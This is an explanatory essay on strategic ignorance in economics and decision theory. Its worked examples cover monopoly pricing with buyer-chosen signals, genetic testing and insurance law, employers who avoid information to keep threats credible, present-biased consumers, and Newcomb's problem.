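The seller is willing to charge 0.715 because that signal makes all prices from 0.204 to 0.87 equally profitable for him. At that price the buyer has no use for more information, because she already knows from the signal whether her value is above or below 0.715. She buys with probability 0.285 and gains about 0.142 on average when she does, so her expected gain is about 0.04. The seller earns 0.715 × 0.285, or about 0.204, exactly what he earned before.

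The buyer's signal is the same in both models, but the conditions on the price differ. When the seller can see the signal, he can choose any price that is best for him, including 0.204. When he cannot see it, the price must also leave the buyer with no reason to learn more. At 0.204 she would want to know whether the object was worth less than the price, which she cannot learn from her signal. Of the prices that are best for him, only 0.715 leaves her with no reason to learn more.

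Ravid and colleagues show that if learning has a cost that shrinks towards zero, play converges to the worst equilibrium, even though full knowledge never leaves her worse off at any given price. To see why, suppose that learning costs a little and she is sure of the price. She would pay only to learn whether to buy, so she would have two possible estimates of the good's value, and the seller would charge one of them. If he charged the lower one, she would always buy, and learning would have been useless. If he charged the higher one, she would gain nothing from buying. In either case, she would not have paid to learn.

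She will therefore pay to learn only if the seller's price is unpredictable, and he will vary his price only if several prices earn him the same profit. This again requires unit-elastic demand, however small the cost of learning. In one of the paper's examples, a signal costs κ times the variance of her estimates. At κ = 1, the seller draws his price uniformly between 0.23 and 0.73. Once κ falls below about 0.75, she uses the signal described above, and he charges about 0.715 with a probability that rises as κ falls, reaching about half at κ = 0.37 and approaching one as κ approaches zero.

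A buyer who already knows what the object is worth gets about three times as much as one who could find out almost for free, and the seller also does better with the informed buyer. Ravid and colleagues suggest this could help explain why experienced traders get better terms than novices. They cite a study of corporate bonds by O'Hara and colleagues in which more active traders got better prices for the same bond on the same day. The study is weak support, since active traders may also get better prices because they have more dealers to turn to.

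As in Osborne's game, then, ignorance helps the buyer only if the other side can observe it.

### Sellers who hold data about the buyer

So far, the seller has known nothing about this particular buyer, but online sellers often have browsing or purchase records that help them guess what a product is worth to someone. In *Countering Price Discrimination with Buyer Information*, Strack and Yang (2024) ask what a buyer should want to know when the seller has such data. In their main example, v is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller can tell from its data whether v is above or below 0.5.

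If she learns only what the seller knows, he charges 0.25 or 0.75 and she gains nothing. She may also gain nothing from information he lacks. Suppose she learns only whether v is above 0.8. The seller can offer a contract under which she pays 0.1 if his data show that v is in the lower half and 0.9 if they show that it is in the upper half, and she must accept or refuse before seeing the data. If she learns that v is below 0.8, her estimate of v is 0.4, and she expects to pay (5/8)(0.1) + (3/8)(0.9) = 0.4. If she learns that v is above 0.8, her estimate is 0.9, and she is certain to pay 0.9. Her expected payment equals her estimate in both cases, so the seller takes the whole surplus. He can do this because what she has learned is correlated with his data.

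If she learns v exactly, she expects to gain 5/32, or about 0.156. This is more than the 0.125 she would expect if the seller had no data, because with data he charges only 0.25 when v is in the lower half and still charges 0.5 when it is in the upper half. Better data for the seller can therefore help a fully informed buyer.

She can do better still if what she learns is statistically independent of what the seller knows. For instance, she could learn where v lies within its half, but not which half it is in. An object worth 0.1 and one worth 0.6 would then give her the same estimate of 0.35. The seller can't use his data to predict her estimate, so he has no reason to charge different prices. On its own this signal gives her only 9/64, or about 0.141. But if she also blurs it to make demand unit-elastic, as in Roesler and Szentes's model, the price falls to about 0.274 and she expects about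 0.23. Strack and Yang prove that the best signal for the buyer always has these two features, whatever data the seller has.

The seller's data still left her worse off, since she could expect 0.296 if he had none. Strack and Yang show that her best outcome can only get worse as the data become more informative. In another of their examples, the seller learns v exactly and she gets nothing.

This protection depends on the buyer being unsure of her own value. Kuwahara and Mikami (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, consider several buyers who know exactly what the good is worth to them, and a platform that also knows. The platform may publish information only if it reveals nothing about any single buyer. With two buyers, it can turn each value into a "key" between 0 and 1, add the two keys and publish the fractional part of the sum. The seller learns nothing about either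 buyer from that number alone. But once the second buyer has reported her value, the seller can subtract her key, recover the first buyer's key and use it to set the first buyer's price. Each buyer's price depends only on the other's report, so neither gains by lying. The privacy rule does not change which divisions of the surplus are possible, and one of these gives all of it to the seller.

The seller may also have reasons not to learn about the buyer. In *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation* (2026), the buyer can invest to raise the good's value to her, and the seller sees a signal of her cost of investing. A buyer who can invest cheaply expects the seller to recognise this and charge her more, so she has less reason to invest. More information can therefore leave the seller strictly worse off. Information about buyers who are unlikely to invest benefits both sides, because it prevents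 some sales from falling through.

Other recent papers study how sellers respond to what buyers learn. Kuwahara's *When Public Information Helps Consumers* (2026) finds that more informative public disclosure always raises the seller's profit but helps consumers only under a condition on the shape of demand. When several goods are for sale, the seller's menu also affects what a buyer wants to learn. In *Bundling against Learning* (2025), the buyer can choose one linear signal about all the goods. Her estimates of their values then rise and fall together, and the seller offers nested bundles, where each larger bundle contains the smaller ones.

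### Showing ignorance or refusing to pay

To benefit from the best signal, the buyer must convince the seller that she has it and will learn nothing more. A public source would be the easiest for him to check. Roesler and Szentes mention Yelp, an app that collects customer reviews, which a shop can read as well as its customers. But the shop cannot see whether a customer has also asked a friend. Ordinary reviews also would not mix good and bad objects in quite the right proportions. However, a buyer who learns only whether v is above 0.618 still gets almost 40 per cent of the improvement that the best signal offers over full knowledge.

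It is easier to believe that the buyer stays ignorant if finding out is costly and she can see the price before she decides whether to do it. Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara (2023), in *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information*, first suppose that she can commit not to look at her signal if the price is above her average value. For an object worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, Roesler and Szentes's best signal leads to a price of 0.187. With the added commitment, a different signal is best for her, the price falls to 0.159, and her expected gain rises from 0.313 to 0.341. The new signal gives her an estimate of 1 with probability 0.318, so a seller who charged 1 would earn 0.318 on average if the buyer looked. But she won't look at that price, and without looking she won't pay more than 0.5.

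Liu and colleagues then replace part of this commitment with a cost of looking. A used-car buyer may buy without a test drive if the price is low, test the car if the price is middling, and stay away if it is high. If she can still commit to looking at certain prices, she never does worse when looking becomes more costly, because the cost makes her threat to stay away at high prices more credible. In Ravid and colleagues' model, a small cost hurts the buyer because she must decide what to learn before she sees the price, and the seller cannot observe her choice.

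A buyer who could bind herself to a purchase rule would not need to stay ignorant, because, as in the demand game, a believed commitment to refuse is worth more to her. Suppose that in the original example she commits to refusing any price above 0.05. If the seller believes her, he charges 0.05, which still earns him a profit because the object is worth nothing to him. She then expects a gain of 0.45 even if she learns nothing about its value, compared with 0.296 from the best signal.

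The policy is again hard to make credible. If the seller charges 0.3 anyway, a buyer whose estimate is 0.5 gains 0.2 by breaking her rule and buying. A buyer with the best signal needs no rule about buying, because she makes the best choice given her estimate at every price. She only has to resist learning more, which would gain her about 0.02 at the expected price. That temptation is much smaller, but it arises every time the plan works, while the first buyer is tempted only if the seller charges a price she has committed to refuse.

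Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption*, combine the two methods. Their buyer relies on an algorithm that uses both the price and her value for the product to determine whether to recommend it. If the algorithm doesn't recommend the product, she never hears of it, so she cannot break the rule. When everyone knows the seller's cost, the best algorithm for her recommends the product only if the price is no higher than the cost and her value is above the price. The seller then charges his cost, and she gets the whole surplus, which is 0.5 in the example above.

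If only the seller knows his cost, the algorithm has to leave him some profit. Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best algorithm recommends every product priced below 0.25 and none priced above 0.5. At a price p between 0.25 and 0.5, it recommends the product only if its value is at least 4p − 1. At a price of 0.4, it does not recommend products worth between 0.4 and 0.6, which the buyer would have wanted, and at 0.3 it recommends some that are worth less than she pays. She expects to gain 1/12, twice the 1/24 she would expect if she knew the value and made her own decisions.

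An algorithm of this kind also protects her better against a seller who has data about her. Ichihashi and Smolin show that if the seller learns something about her value and the algorithm adjusts optimally, his prices vary more but neither side's average payoff changes. This protects her only if she leaves the search to the algorithm. If she can find the product and its price herself, she can buy it at prices the algorithm would have rejected, and a seller who knows this has less reason to lower his price.

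## A patient whose test result would cost her insurance

Information can also hurt a buyer when the seller has no power over the price. Suppose a patient has wealth of 100 and a 50% chance of an illness that would cost her 64. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, so she is risk-averse and prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Insurers compete until they charge only what they expect to pay out, so full cover costs her 32, and she keeps 68 whether or not she falls ill. Her utility is then √68, or about 8.25.

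Now suppose she first takes a free test that shows for certain whether she will fall ill, and insurers see the result. After a good result, she needs no insurance and keeps 100. After a bad one, insurers know they would pay out 64, so they charge 64, and she has 36 left. Before the test, her expected utility is ½√100 + ½√36 = 8, the same as from having 64 for certain. Without the test she has 68, so she should be willing to pay up to 4 to remain untested.

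Her average wealth is 68 with or without the test, and insurers break even in both cases, so her loss from the test benefits nobody. The test leaves her facing the same risk as someone who cannot buy insurance. Ignoring the result would not help her, because insurers will sell full cover for 32 only while neither side knows whether she will fall ill.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, whose 1971 paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* derived it for people who trade directly with each other, without an insurance company. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 in a wet year and 36 in a dry one, while another harvests 36 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. If both kinds of year are equally likely, they will agree in advance to share, and each will have 68 for certain. If someone announces the weather before they agree, the farmer with the good harvest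 has no reason to share it. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal such a fact before they traded.

Most medical tests are less conclusive than the patient's, and her loss shrinks quickly as the test becomes less conclusive. Suppose a bad result raises her chance of illness to 3/4 and a good one lowers it to 1/4. Full cover then costs 48 or 16, leaving her with 52 or 84. That gamble is worth about 67 to her, so she loses about 1 instead of 4. She can still insure fully against the illness, but she bears the risk of a result that makes the insurance expensive.

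### Buying first, hiding the result and treating the illness

The table shows how the patient's position changes with the assumptions. The last column gives the certain sum she would value as highly as her prospects before the test.

| | Wealth after a good result | Wealth after a bad result | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She insures and never tests | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| She tests first and insurers see the result | 100 | 36 | 64 |
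| She insures first and then tests | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| She alone tests in secret, then decides whether to insure | 100 | 68 | 83 |
| Everyone tests in secret | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| She tests first, insurers see the result, and treatment cuts the cost of illness to 40 | 100 | 60 | 79 |

If she buys insurance before the test, the result cannot change what she pays. Hirshleifer likewise found that people who had already traded had no net reason to seek or avoid information that nobody could put to productive use. Buying first protects her only if the policy binds both sides. If she could cancel after a good result and get her premium back, the insurer would keep only the customers who were going to fall ill, and 32 would no longer cover its costs. If the insurer could raise the premium after a bad result, she would be back at 36. According to a review of the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing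 and Insurance* (2026), insurers cannot change the terms of most long-term policies in Britain once the customer has accepted them.

A secret test benefits her at the insurer's expense. She buys cover for 32 after a bad result and goes without it after a good one, so the test is worth about 15 to her. Other customers have the same incentive. *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market* (Hoy and Polborn, 1998) shows that people have a reason to learn their risk if insurers cannot observe whether they have done so, but that the test's existence then affects the premium.

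Suppose insurers sell only full cover and a share t of customers test in secret. Those with good results stop buying, so more than half of the remaining customers fall ill, and the break-even price rises to 64/(2 − t). This is adverse selection, in which insurance attracts mainly the people most likely to claim. An untested customer will pay at most 36, since going without insurance is worth 64 to her. The price passes 36 once more than two in nine customers have tested. The untested customers then leave, and only people who are certain to fall ill still want cover, at a price of 64.

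All the customers would therefore pay to prevent the test's invention, though each of them would take it if she could do so in secret. In *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, Friedman makes this argument about a test for heart attack risk. He adds that it holds only if the harm from adverse selection exceeds the benefit people get from knowing more about their health.

As in the earlier cases, ignorance would protect the patient if insurers could observe it. If they could see who had taken the test, even without seeing the results, they could keep selling cover for 32 to people who had not.

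Now suppose the result does help with treatment, and early warning reduces the cost of the illness from 64 to L. If insurers see the result, her expected utility from testing is ½√100 + ½√(100 − L), which is more than the √68 she gets from insuring without the test whenever L is below about 57.8. Treatment therefore needs to save only a little over 6 of the 64 for her to want the test, even though she loses the insurance. The expected saving is then only about 3, less than the 4 she would pay to avoid a useless test, but it comes when she is poorest and extra money adds most to her utility.

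If treatment cuts the cost to 40, testing leaves her about 11 better off than staying untested and insured. She would do slightly better still by buying cover before the test. An insurer that knew she would take the test and the treatment could sell her cover for 20, leaving her with 80 instead of the equivalent of 79. The Hirshleifer effect still costs her about 1, but the medical benefit is much larger.

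### What insurers may use in 2026

A law that stops insurers from using test results protects a patient who gets bad news, but it exposes insurers to adverse selection. Countries have chosen different compromises.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bans the use of genetic test results in health insurance and employment (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023, *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*). The Act does not apply to life insurers, according to the *Study protocol* of A-GLIMMER, the Australian research project that includes the 2023 survey. An American who wants life insurance may therefore face something close to the worked example, and has a reason to buy the policy before taking a test.

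Under the British Code, an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers, insurers may ask for only one predictive test result, meaning one that forecasts disease in someone without symptoms. The permitted test is for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and insurers may ask for the result only if the life cover exceeds £500,000. In 2024, 93 per cent of new life policies were below that limit. The limit also restricts how much life cover a person can buy without disclosing a bad result. Insurers have not applied to add another test in over 20 years, and the March 2026 review found them largely content with their protection against better-informed customers. Later that month, the UK government added text to the Code about the process for changing which tests insurers may ask about.

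Australia has gone further with a statutory ban that took effect on 8 October 2026. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, gives the maximum penalty as A$1.65 million. From July 2019, the industry's own moratorium had stopped life insurers from using genetic results for death cover up to A$500,000, without government oversight. Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026) describes the ban as a clear departure from self-regulation.

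The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) sets no upper limit on the cover it protects. Insurers may still take account of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed, but they may not ask for genetic results, or ask whether an applicant or her blood relatives have had a test or plan to have one. Insurers therefore cannot reward an applicant for staying untested, because they are not allowed to find out whether she has been tested. Hoy and Polborn's customers have a reason to test in this situation. Adverse selection could follow, although an applicant with no diagnosis no longer has to worry that a test will raise her premium. The minister must have the rules reviewed every five years, including for unintended consequences.

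Both countries let applicants benefit from good test results. If a British applicant volunteers a result to offset a bad family history, the insurer may take it into account. An Australian insurer may use a volunteered result if the applicant consents in writing and is not disadvantaged. Such exceptions can bring back some of the risk a ban is meant to remove. If one customer in five takes the less conclusive test, and those with good results show them and pay 16, the customers who show nothing include everyone with a bad result, so their price rises from 32 to about 34. The Australian Act limits this by forbidding insurers to offer incentives for disclosure, which would presumably rule out advertising a discount for good results.

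These arrangements will be harder to sustain if genetic tests get better at predicting disease. Single-gene tests predict only a few diseases well, but Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Prediction and Adverse Selection* (2025) reports work by Azevedo, Beauchamp and Linnér on indexes that predict a person's risk of disease by combining the small effects of many genetic variants. A ban on insurers' use of genetic results may also make testing less useful. Crainich's *Self-Insurance With Genetic Testing Tools* (2017) models people who use their results to choose how much to spend on prevention, and finds that such a ban cancels the benefits of testing when everyone buys the same insurance contract.

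### Do people avoid tests because of insurers?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of bowel cancer in Victoria, Australia, *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?* (Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues, 2009). From 1999 to 2003, the researchers offered participants genetic testing without mentioning insurance. In a later period, they told participants how a result might affect their insurance. The share who declined testing rose from 20 to 50 per cent, according to the trade report *Life insurance fears deter genetic tests*.

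The study recorded what people did when offered a real test, which is more informative than asking what they would do. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so other changes between the periods may account for part of the difference. The sample was also small, at 106 people from 25 families (Medical Xpress, *Fear of insurance rejection deters potentially life saving genetic tests*, 2009), and relatives may well influence each other's decisions. A rise of 30 percentage points is still large enough to suggest that the warning had some effect.

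Studies that ask people for their reasons also find concern about insurance, though they cannot show how many people would have tested without that concern. The A-GLIMMER protocol reports that 25 per cent of those who declined to join MedSeq, an American study that put genetic results in participants' medical records, gave fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason. In *Breast Cancer Risk Estimation and Personal Insurance*, a small Canadian study, 22 respondents, or 63 per cent, said they would be reluctant to have a genetic screening test if insurers could see the results. The question was hypothetical, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would actually refuse.

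Tiller and colleagues surveyed 367 Australians between October 2021 and February 2022, more than two years after the moratorium began. Of those who answered the question, 84 per cent had never heard of it. Only 54 people had, and 12 of them said it had influenced their decision about testing. The survey is better evidence of poor publicity than of whether such protection works, because a moratorium can hardly reassure people who don't know about it. It is also a poor guide to how many people avoid testing, because the researchers recruited largely through patient groups and 89 per cent of respondents had already had a test.

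In Britain, the evidence that people delay tests because of insurance is only anecdotal, and the government has promised to gather more before its next three-yearly review. The new Australian ban could provide better evidence, since researchers can compare how many people take tests before and after October 2026. They would need to separate the ban's effect from the general growth in genetic testing.

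An ideal agent would often choose differently from the people in Victoria who declined testing. Early warning of bowel cancer can save a life, so the medical benefit probably outweighs the loss of insurance for most people at risk. Someone who can still get cover at an acceptable price can buy it before taking the test. Fear of insurers is therefore a better reason to postpone a useful test than to refuse it, as long as the delay is medically safe. The Australian interview study *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* found that some participants and their relatives avoided testing because of insurance, but most had gone ahead, which suggests that they valued the medical information more than the insurance.

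The case for staying untested is stronger when doctors can do little with the result. Huntington's disease has long been the main example, although some people decline that test out of dread rather than concern about insurance. The British review cites an early trial, announced in September 2025, in which a gene therapy slowed the disease by an average of 75 per cent over three years. If the treatment proves effective and early diagnosis improves its results, the case for testing would be stronger.

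### Whether the market is at fault

One objection is that the patient's knowledge does her no harm, and that the fault lies with a market that charges sick people more. The harm does come through the price of her insurance. If nobody changed that price in response to her result, she would lose nothing by learning it.

The effect occurs even when markets are perfect and have no trading costs, as Hirshleifer assumed, and when insurers make no profit. In the example, they charge 64 after a bad result because the cover will cost them 64. Insurance lets people share a risk before they know who will suffer the loss, and once everyone knows, those who will be healthy have no reason to join.

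A market could also offer insurance against the test result itself, which the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1994 as "genetic insurance." In the example, the patient could pay 32 for a policy that paid her 64 after a bad result, leaving her with 68 either way. In his Marginal Revolution post *Genetic Insurance* (2024), Tabarrok describes an extension by Helene Schernberg, who shows that such a policy would be useful even to people with full health insurance that cannot be taken away. They could use it to spend more in the years when they expect to be healthy. The patient would have to buy the policy before learning the result, and the insurer would have to be sure that she had not already taken the test in secret.

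A government could instead require everyone to buy cover at 32. People with good results could not leave, so adverse selection would not begin, and the patient could take the test without risking her insurance. Some people would later find they had paid for cover they did not need, but everyone in the example would, before testing, prefer this rule to a market where insurers see the results.

Both remedies set what she pays for insurance before her test result can affect it. If neither is available, she can't create one by herself, and she is better off waiting to be tested until she has bought insurance, unless the result would guide treatment valuable enough to outweigh what she could lose on insurance.

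## An employer who stays uninformed so that a threat stays credible

The second mover in the demand game could not credibly promise to refuse bad deals, so he avoided seeing the deal. An employer who threatens to dismiss any worker who fails has a similar problem. Once she learns why a worker failed, she may want to forgive him, and a worker who expects this has less reason to try. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) shows that cheaper information about a worker's performance can therefore weaken incentives and leave the employer worse off.

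This invented example is much simpler than Crémer's model. An employer hires a worker for two periods. Half of all workers are able, and at first neither she nor the worker knows whether he is. In the first period he produces 20 if he is able and makes an effort, and otherwise nothing. Effort costs him 2, and keeping the job for the second period is worth 10 to him. In the second period effort no longer matters. An able worker produces 20 and any other produces nothing, so a replacement produces 10 on average. The figures leave out wages, which are the same in every case.

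Suppose the employer sees only output. If she expects workers to make an effort, she concludes that a worker who fails is not able, and replaces him. A worker who makes the effort keeps his job half the time, so his expected payoff is 5 − 2 = 3. If he makes none, he loses the job and gets 0, so he makes the effort. The employer expects 10 in the first period. In the second, she has an able worker half the time and a replacement otherwise, so she expects 15, for a total of 25.

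If she also sees whether the worker is able, she keeps every able worker, whatever he produced, because he will yield 20 and a replacement only 10. Effort no longer affects anyone's chance of keeping the job, so nobody makes any. She gets nothing in the first period and still expects 15 in the second, so the information leaves her 10 worse off.

Information about workers' ability would not have helped the employer even if they had kept trying, because their output would already have shown her who was able. It tells her something new only about workers who have not tried, and gives her a reason to keep some of them.

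Not knowing who is able makes the employer's threat possible but does not guarantee that it works, because the threat also depends on how she interprets a failure. If she expected workers to make no effort, she would learn nothing about ability from a failure and would have no reason to prefer a replacement to the worker she had. If she then kept everyone, workers would make no effort, as she expected.

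### When finding out becomes cheaper

Crémer's result is about the cost of information. To see why the cost matters, suppose that an able worker who makes an effort still fails one time in five through bad luck. After a failure, the employer puts the probability that the worker is able at 1/6. Keeping him would yield about 3.3 on average, so she replaces him. A worker who makes an effort keeps his job 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to him, so the threat still works. The employer expects 8 in the first period and 14 in the second, a total of 22.

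Some of the workers she dismisses are able, and she could identify them by investigating each failure. One investigation in six would save an able worker and gain her 10, so investigating is worth about 1.67 to her. If it costs 2, she won't do it, and workers know that she won't. If it costs only 1, she investigates every failure. Able workers then keep their jobs whatever they do, so nobody makes an effort, and she expects 15 − 1 = 14. Cheaper investigations have reduced her expected total from 22 to 14. (Even at a cost of 2, she would investigate if she expected workers to make no effort, because half of those who failed would then be able.)

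In most of the earlier cases, the other party had to see that the agent was ignorant. Here the worker only needs to know that investigating would cost the employer more than it is worth.

Crémer briefly applies the result to the theory of the firm, which asks, among other things, why companies buy some of their parts from outsiders. One possible reason is that a company that owns its supplier can find out why a delivery was late and will often excuse it, whereas an ordinary customer sees only that the parts did not come and goes elsewhere. A later paper, *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer 2010), shows that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

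### What a binding contract would change

The employer benefits from ignorance only because she cannot commit to dismissing every worker who fails. If a contract forced her to do so, she could learn which workers were able without weakening the threat, and her expected payoff would still be 22.

A better contract would use the information. For instance, it could require her to give able workers who failed a slightly less than even chance of keeping the job, decided by lottery, and to dismiss everyone else who failed. An able worker would then keep his job about 90 per cent of the time if he tried and about 50 per cent of the time if he did not. Since a worker has an even chance of being able, trying is worth just over 2 to him, enough to make the effort worthwhile. The table gives the employer's expected total in the version with bad luck, assuming information about ability is free.

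| | No binding contract | Best of these binding contracts |
|---|---|---|
| She sees only output | 22 | 22 |
| She also sees ability | 15 | about 22.5 |

The value of the information is −7 without a contract and about 0.5 with one.

Such a contract is hard to keep in force. When an able worker fails, he and the employer each gain 10 if he stays, so both would like to cancel the contract. A court will not normally enforce terms that both parties have agreed to drop. In Crémer's model too, better information makes a commitment not to renegotiate less credible.

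An ignorant employer needs nobody to enforce her threat to dismiss a worker who fails, because after a failure she expects a replacement to do better. But ignorance makes the threat credible only if dismissal is her best choice given what she knows. If finding a replacement cost her 7, she would keep a worker who had failed even without knowing whether he was able, so the threat would not be credible. A contract that neither side could escape would still make workers try.

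### Lenders who cannot refuse a second loan

Banks may also be unable to carry out a useful threat. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, consider an entrepreneur who needs a loan of 1. A good project finishes in one period and repays the bank. A poor one needs a second loan of 1 and never earns back the full 2. The bank cannot tell them apart until it has made the first loan, and stopping the project then would not recover that money. It will therefore lend again if it expects the finished project to bring in more than 1. Entrepreneurs with poor projects gain from finishing them but lose if the bank stops them halfway, so they apply only because they expect the second loan. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, an idea that János Kornai developed to describe socialist firms whose losses the state always covered.

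Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing the capital between two banks can solve the problem. The first bank has only 1 unit of capital to lend, so a poor project must get its second loan from another bank. The first bank can improve the project's prospects by monitoring it, but the second bank cannot see how much monitoring the first has done.

Suppose, with figures invented to fit their model, that a finished poor project pays either 4 or nothing. The first bank can give the project a probability a of paying 4 by spending 2.5a² on monitoring. A bank with enough capital for both loans would choose a = 0.8 and expect 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 after monitoring costs. It would therefore make the second loan, although it would lose 0.4 on the project as a whole.

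With two banks, the second must get back 1 on average. If it expected a to be 0.8, it would ask for 1.25 when the project paid. That would leave the first bank only 2.75 of the 4, so it would monitor less, choosing a = 0.55. If the second bank expected 0.55, it would ask for about 1.82, and the first would monitor less still. With these figures, whatever level of monitoring the second bank expects, the first will choose less, so the second refuses to lend. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and do not apply.

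The second bank's ignorance of the first bank's monitoring is the useful ignorance here. It reduces the value of continuing the project, whereas Crémer's employer doesn't know which workers are worth keeping. The first bank learns that a project is poor whether there is one bank or two, and nobody turns down information. In a 1990 version of their paper, Dewatripont and Maskin had the bank gather information it could use to improve the project's return, instead of monitoring the project. That version is closer to Crémer's model, because a bank that gathers less information has less reason to continue.

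Their model also needs something to make a threat credible, as ignorance does for the employer, because they assume that the bank and the entrepreneur can renegotiate any promise not to lend again. If such a promise were binding, a single bank could deter entrepreneurs with poor projects. Dividing the capital can also lead entrepreneurs to choose quicker, less profitable projects, because some very profitable ones take two periods and lenders cannot distinguish them from poor ones halfway through.

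### A later self who would misuse the answer

A person can face the employer's problem alone if he will want something different tomorrow from what he wants today. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study such a person, who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm him later. He can learn about the size of the risk for free, but he cannot commit himself to what he will consume or learn in future. Carrillo and Mariotti show that he may choose to stop learning before he knows the risk.

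*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) builds on a simple version of this model. A person decides on each of two days whether to consume something, such as a cigarette. Smoking gives him a pleasure of 1 that day and, with probability θ, causes a harm of C two days later. He is present-biased, which means he multiplies the value of everything after the current day by a factor β below 1. In the paper's example, β is 1/2, C is 3, and he does not otherwise discount the future.

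The expected harm from one day's smoking therefore counts as 1.5θ when he decides. He smokes today if θ is below 2/3, which makes this harm less than 1, and he will apply the same rule tomorrow. But today he also gives tomorrow's pleasure only half weight, so smoking on both days is worth 1 + 0.5 − 3θ to him now, which is positive only if θ is below 1/2. If he knows that θ is between 1/2 and 2/3, he will smoke on both days even though today he would prefer to smoke on neither.

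Now suppose the risk is either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability. If he does not find out which, he puts it at 0.7 and smokes on neither day, which is worth 0. If he learns it is 0.8, he also does not smoke. If he learns it is 0.6, he smokes on both days, which is worth 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 to him today. The information is therefore worth −0.15.

As with the employer, the information would be valuable if the smoker could make a binding commitment. If he could decide today what he would do tomorrow, and learned that the risk was 0.6, he would smoke today and not tomorrow. That plan is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the information would be worth 0.05.

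His ignorance helps only if it lasts. If tomorrow is the last day and he can look up the risk then, he will, because he will have no later days on which to misuse the answer. Today, he expects to lose 0.2 on average if he looks tomorrow and 0.15 if he looks now, so he may as well look now. If there is always another day, he has a reason not to look as long as he expects not to look later either. At every stage of Carrillo and Mariotti's model, he prefers any equilibrium in which he stops learning early to the one in which he learns everything.

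Like the buyer facing a monopolist, he may do best with partial information. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything between 0.4 and 1. If he learns nothing, he does not smoke and gets 0. If he learns the exact risk, he expects −0.044. If he learns only whether the risk is above 1/2, he expects 0.025, because a warning raises his estimate to 0.75, which is high enough to stop him. Mariotti and colleagues prove that a warning with a single cut-off is always among the best ways to inform him. The more present-biased he is, the higher the cut-off must be for the warning to work, so people with somewhat lower risks may not get a warning that would benefit them.

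### Whether the smoker is an ideal agent

The smoker updates correctly, has no feelings about his own beliefs, and maximises expected utility each day by that day's preferences. But he is not an ideal agent over the two days, because his preferences change between the two decisions. Good's theorem assumes that they stay the same. If β were 1, he would carry out his plans for tomorrow, and free information could not hurt him.

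Caring more about the present is arguably not a mistake, since expected utility theory does not prescribe what people should want. Impatience alone would not cause the smoker's problem, because someone who discounted each further day by the same factor could be very impatient and still carry out his plans. His problem is that he values tomorrow's pleasure differently once tomorrow comes. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* supports this emphasis on consistency over time. It gives conditions under which a dynamically consistent agent always prefers more information, and they do not require expected utility theory's independence axiom.

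It is more accurate to treat the smoker on each day as a separate ideal agent. Today's self then plays a game against tomorrow's, who will remember whatever today's self learns. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, lists self-control problems among the reasons for ignorance that arise within one individual, and treats strategic ignorance separately. That classification fits the person as a whole but obscures how closely the smoker's reasoning resembles the employer's. Both avoid information because they expect someone to act on it in a way they now want to prevent.

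The employer, however, wants as much output as possible over the two periods, both when she makes the threat and when she would have to carry it out. By then the worker has either worked hard or not, and dismissing him cannot change what he produced in the first period. She can therefore be an ideal agent throughout and still do better by not finding out who is able.

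## A chooser who would pay not to look inside Newcomb's boxes

Even an agent whose wishes never change, unlike the smoker's, can have reason to avoid learning a fact if she faces a predictor. A predictor is a party that forecasts how she will choose and acts on the forecast.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in B if it expected her to take only B, and otherwise left B empty. In what follows, dollars stand for utility.

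Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If she learned she would take only B, she would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned she would take both, she would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only B.

Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act with the best expected effects. Let p be the probability that B is full. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, so taking only B is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A causal agent therefore takes both. She knows that the predictor has probably foreseen this, so she expects $11,000.

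Philosophers still disagree about which agent is right. Both count as ideal agents, and they differ only over which probabilities belong in the calculation.

### A free look at the opaque box

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem called "Optional Newcomb". The experimenters will show the chooser what is in B before she decides, unless she pays them $1. The predictor reliably foresees both whether she will pay and what she will take.

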